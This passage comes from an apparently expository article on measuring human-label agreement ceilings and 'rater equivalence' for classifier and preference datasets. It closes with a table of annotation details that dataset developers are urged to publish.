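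Using the same labels twice can set a ceiling too high. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' preferences, reports that a single designer matches the rest of a five-person panel 74.1% of the time, but its formula counts each designer's own vote as part of the majority. Five people flipping coins would score 69% by the same formula. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) avoids this problem by estimating the ceiling from half the annotators and scoring models against the other half. It treats a score clearly above the ceiling as a sign of a mistake, such as test labels leaking to the model.

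Resnick and colleagues offer a more intuitive way to report a score. They set aside one rater's labels as the standard, combine the labels of a panel of one or more other raters into a prediction, and score both the prediction and the model against that standard. The model's rater equivalence is the size of the smallest panel that does as well as the model. A classifier of personal attacks on Wikipedia matched 7.63 raters, meaning eight raters on 63% of the comments and seven on the rest. A classifier of news credibility matched only 0.48. Reddit's vote totals matched 2.39 raters at predicting which of two images people would prefer, although most of the images had hundreds or thousands of votes.

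Careless raters inflate a model's rater equivalence. Suppose every pair has an answer that all careful raters would choose, and a model chooses it 90% of the time. The model does worse than one careful rater. But if 40% of the raters' labels are random, each rater chooses that answer only 80% of the time, and the same model does about as well as a majority vote of three raters. Rater equivalence can also differ between communities, so Resnick and colleagues suggest calculating it separately for each, using raters from that community.

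### What a dataset should publish

Other researchers can apply these methods only if the developer releases more than the final labels. Jha could not use PRISM, where no two people rated the same item, or HelpSteer2, which has no annotator identities.

| Publish | Why |
|---|---|
| Every label, with an anonymous annotator ID and relevant background | To score a model against individuals and communities |
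| The order of the responses and the time of each label | To detect side-clicking and rushed work |
| All repeated answers, including those that changed | To estimate noise and score ceilings |
| Ties, objections to both responses and "cannot judge" as separate answers | To avoid counting them as preferences |
| Flagged annotators' labels, with the reason for each flag | To test whether removing them changes the result |
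| The exclusion rule, and how many people it removed from each community | To reproduce the filter and check whom it affects |

Bazaid and Zubiaga kept every individual label, reported excluding no annotators, and marked the 414 comments that had served as attention checks. They also repeated 96 comments, on which annotators matched their earlier answers 93.4% of the time.

Vague exclusion rules are harder to assess. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports removing 151 of 972 judgements for incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or "other abnormal annotator behaviors", and nobody could reproduce the last criterion from that description. Any cut-off is also partly arbitrary, since Ghafouri and colleagues found no separate cluster of bad annotators in the PluriHarms data. If developers publish the underlying measurements as well as the flags, others can move the cut-off and see whether a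 community's result changes.
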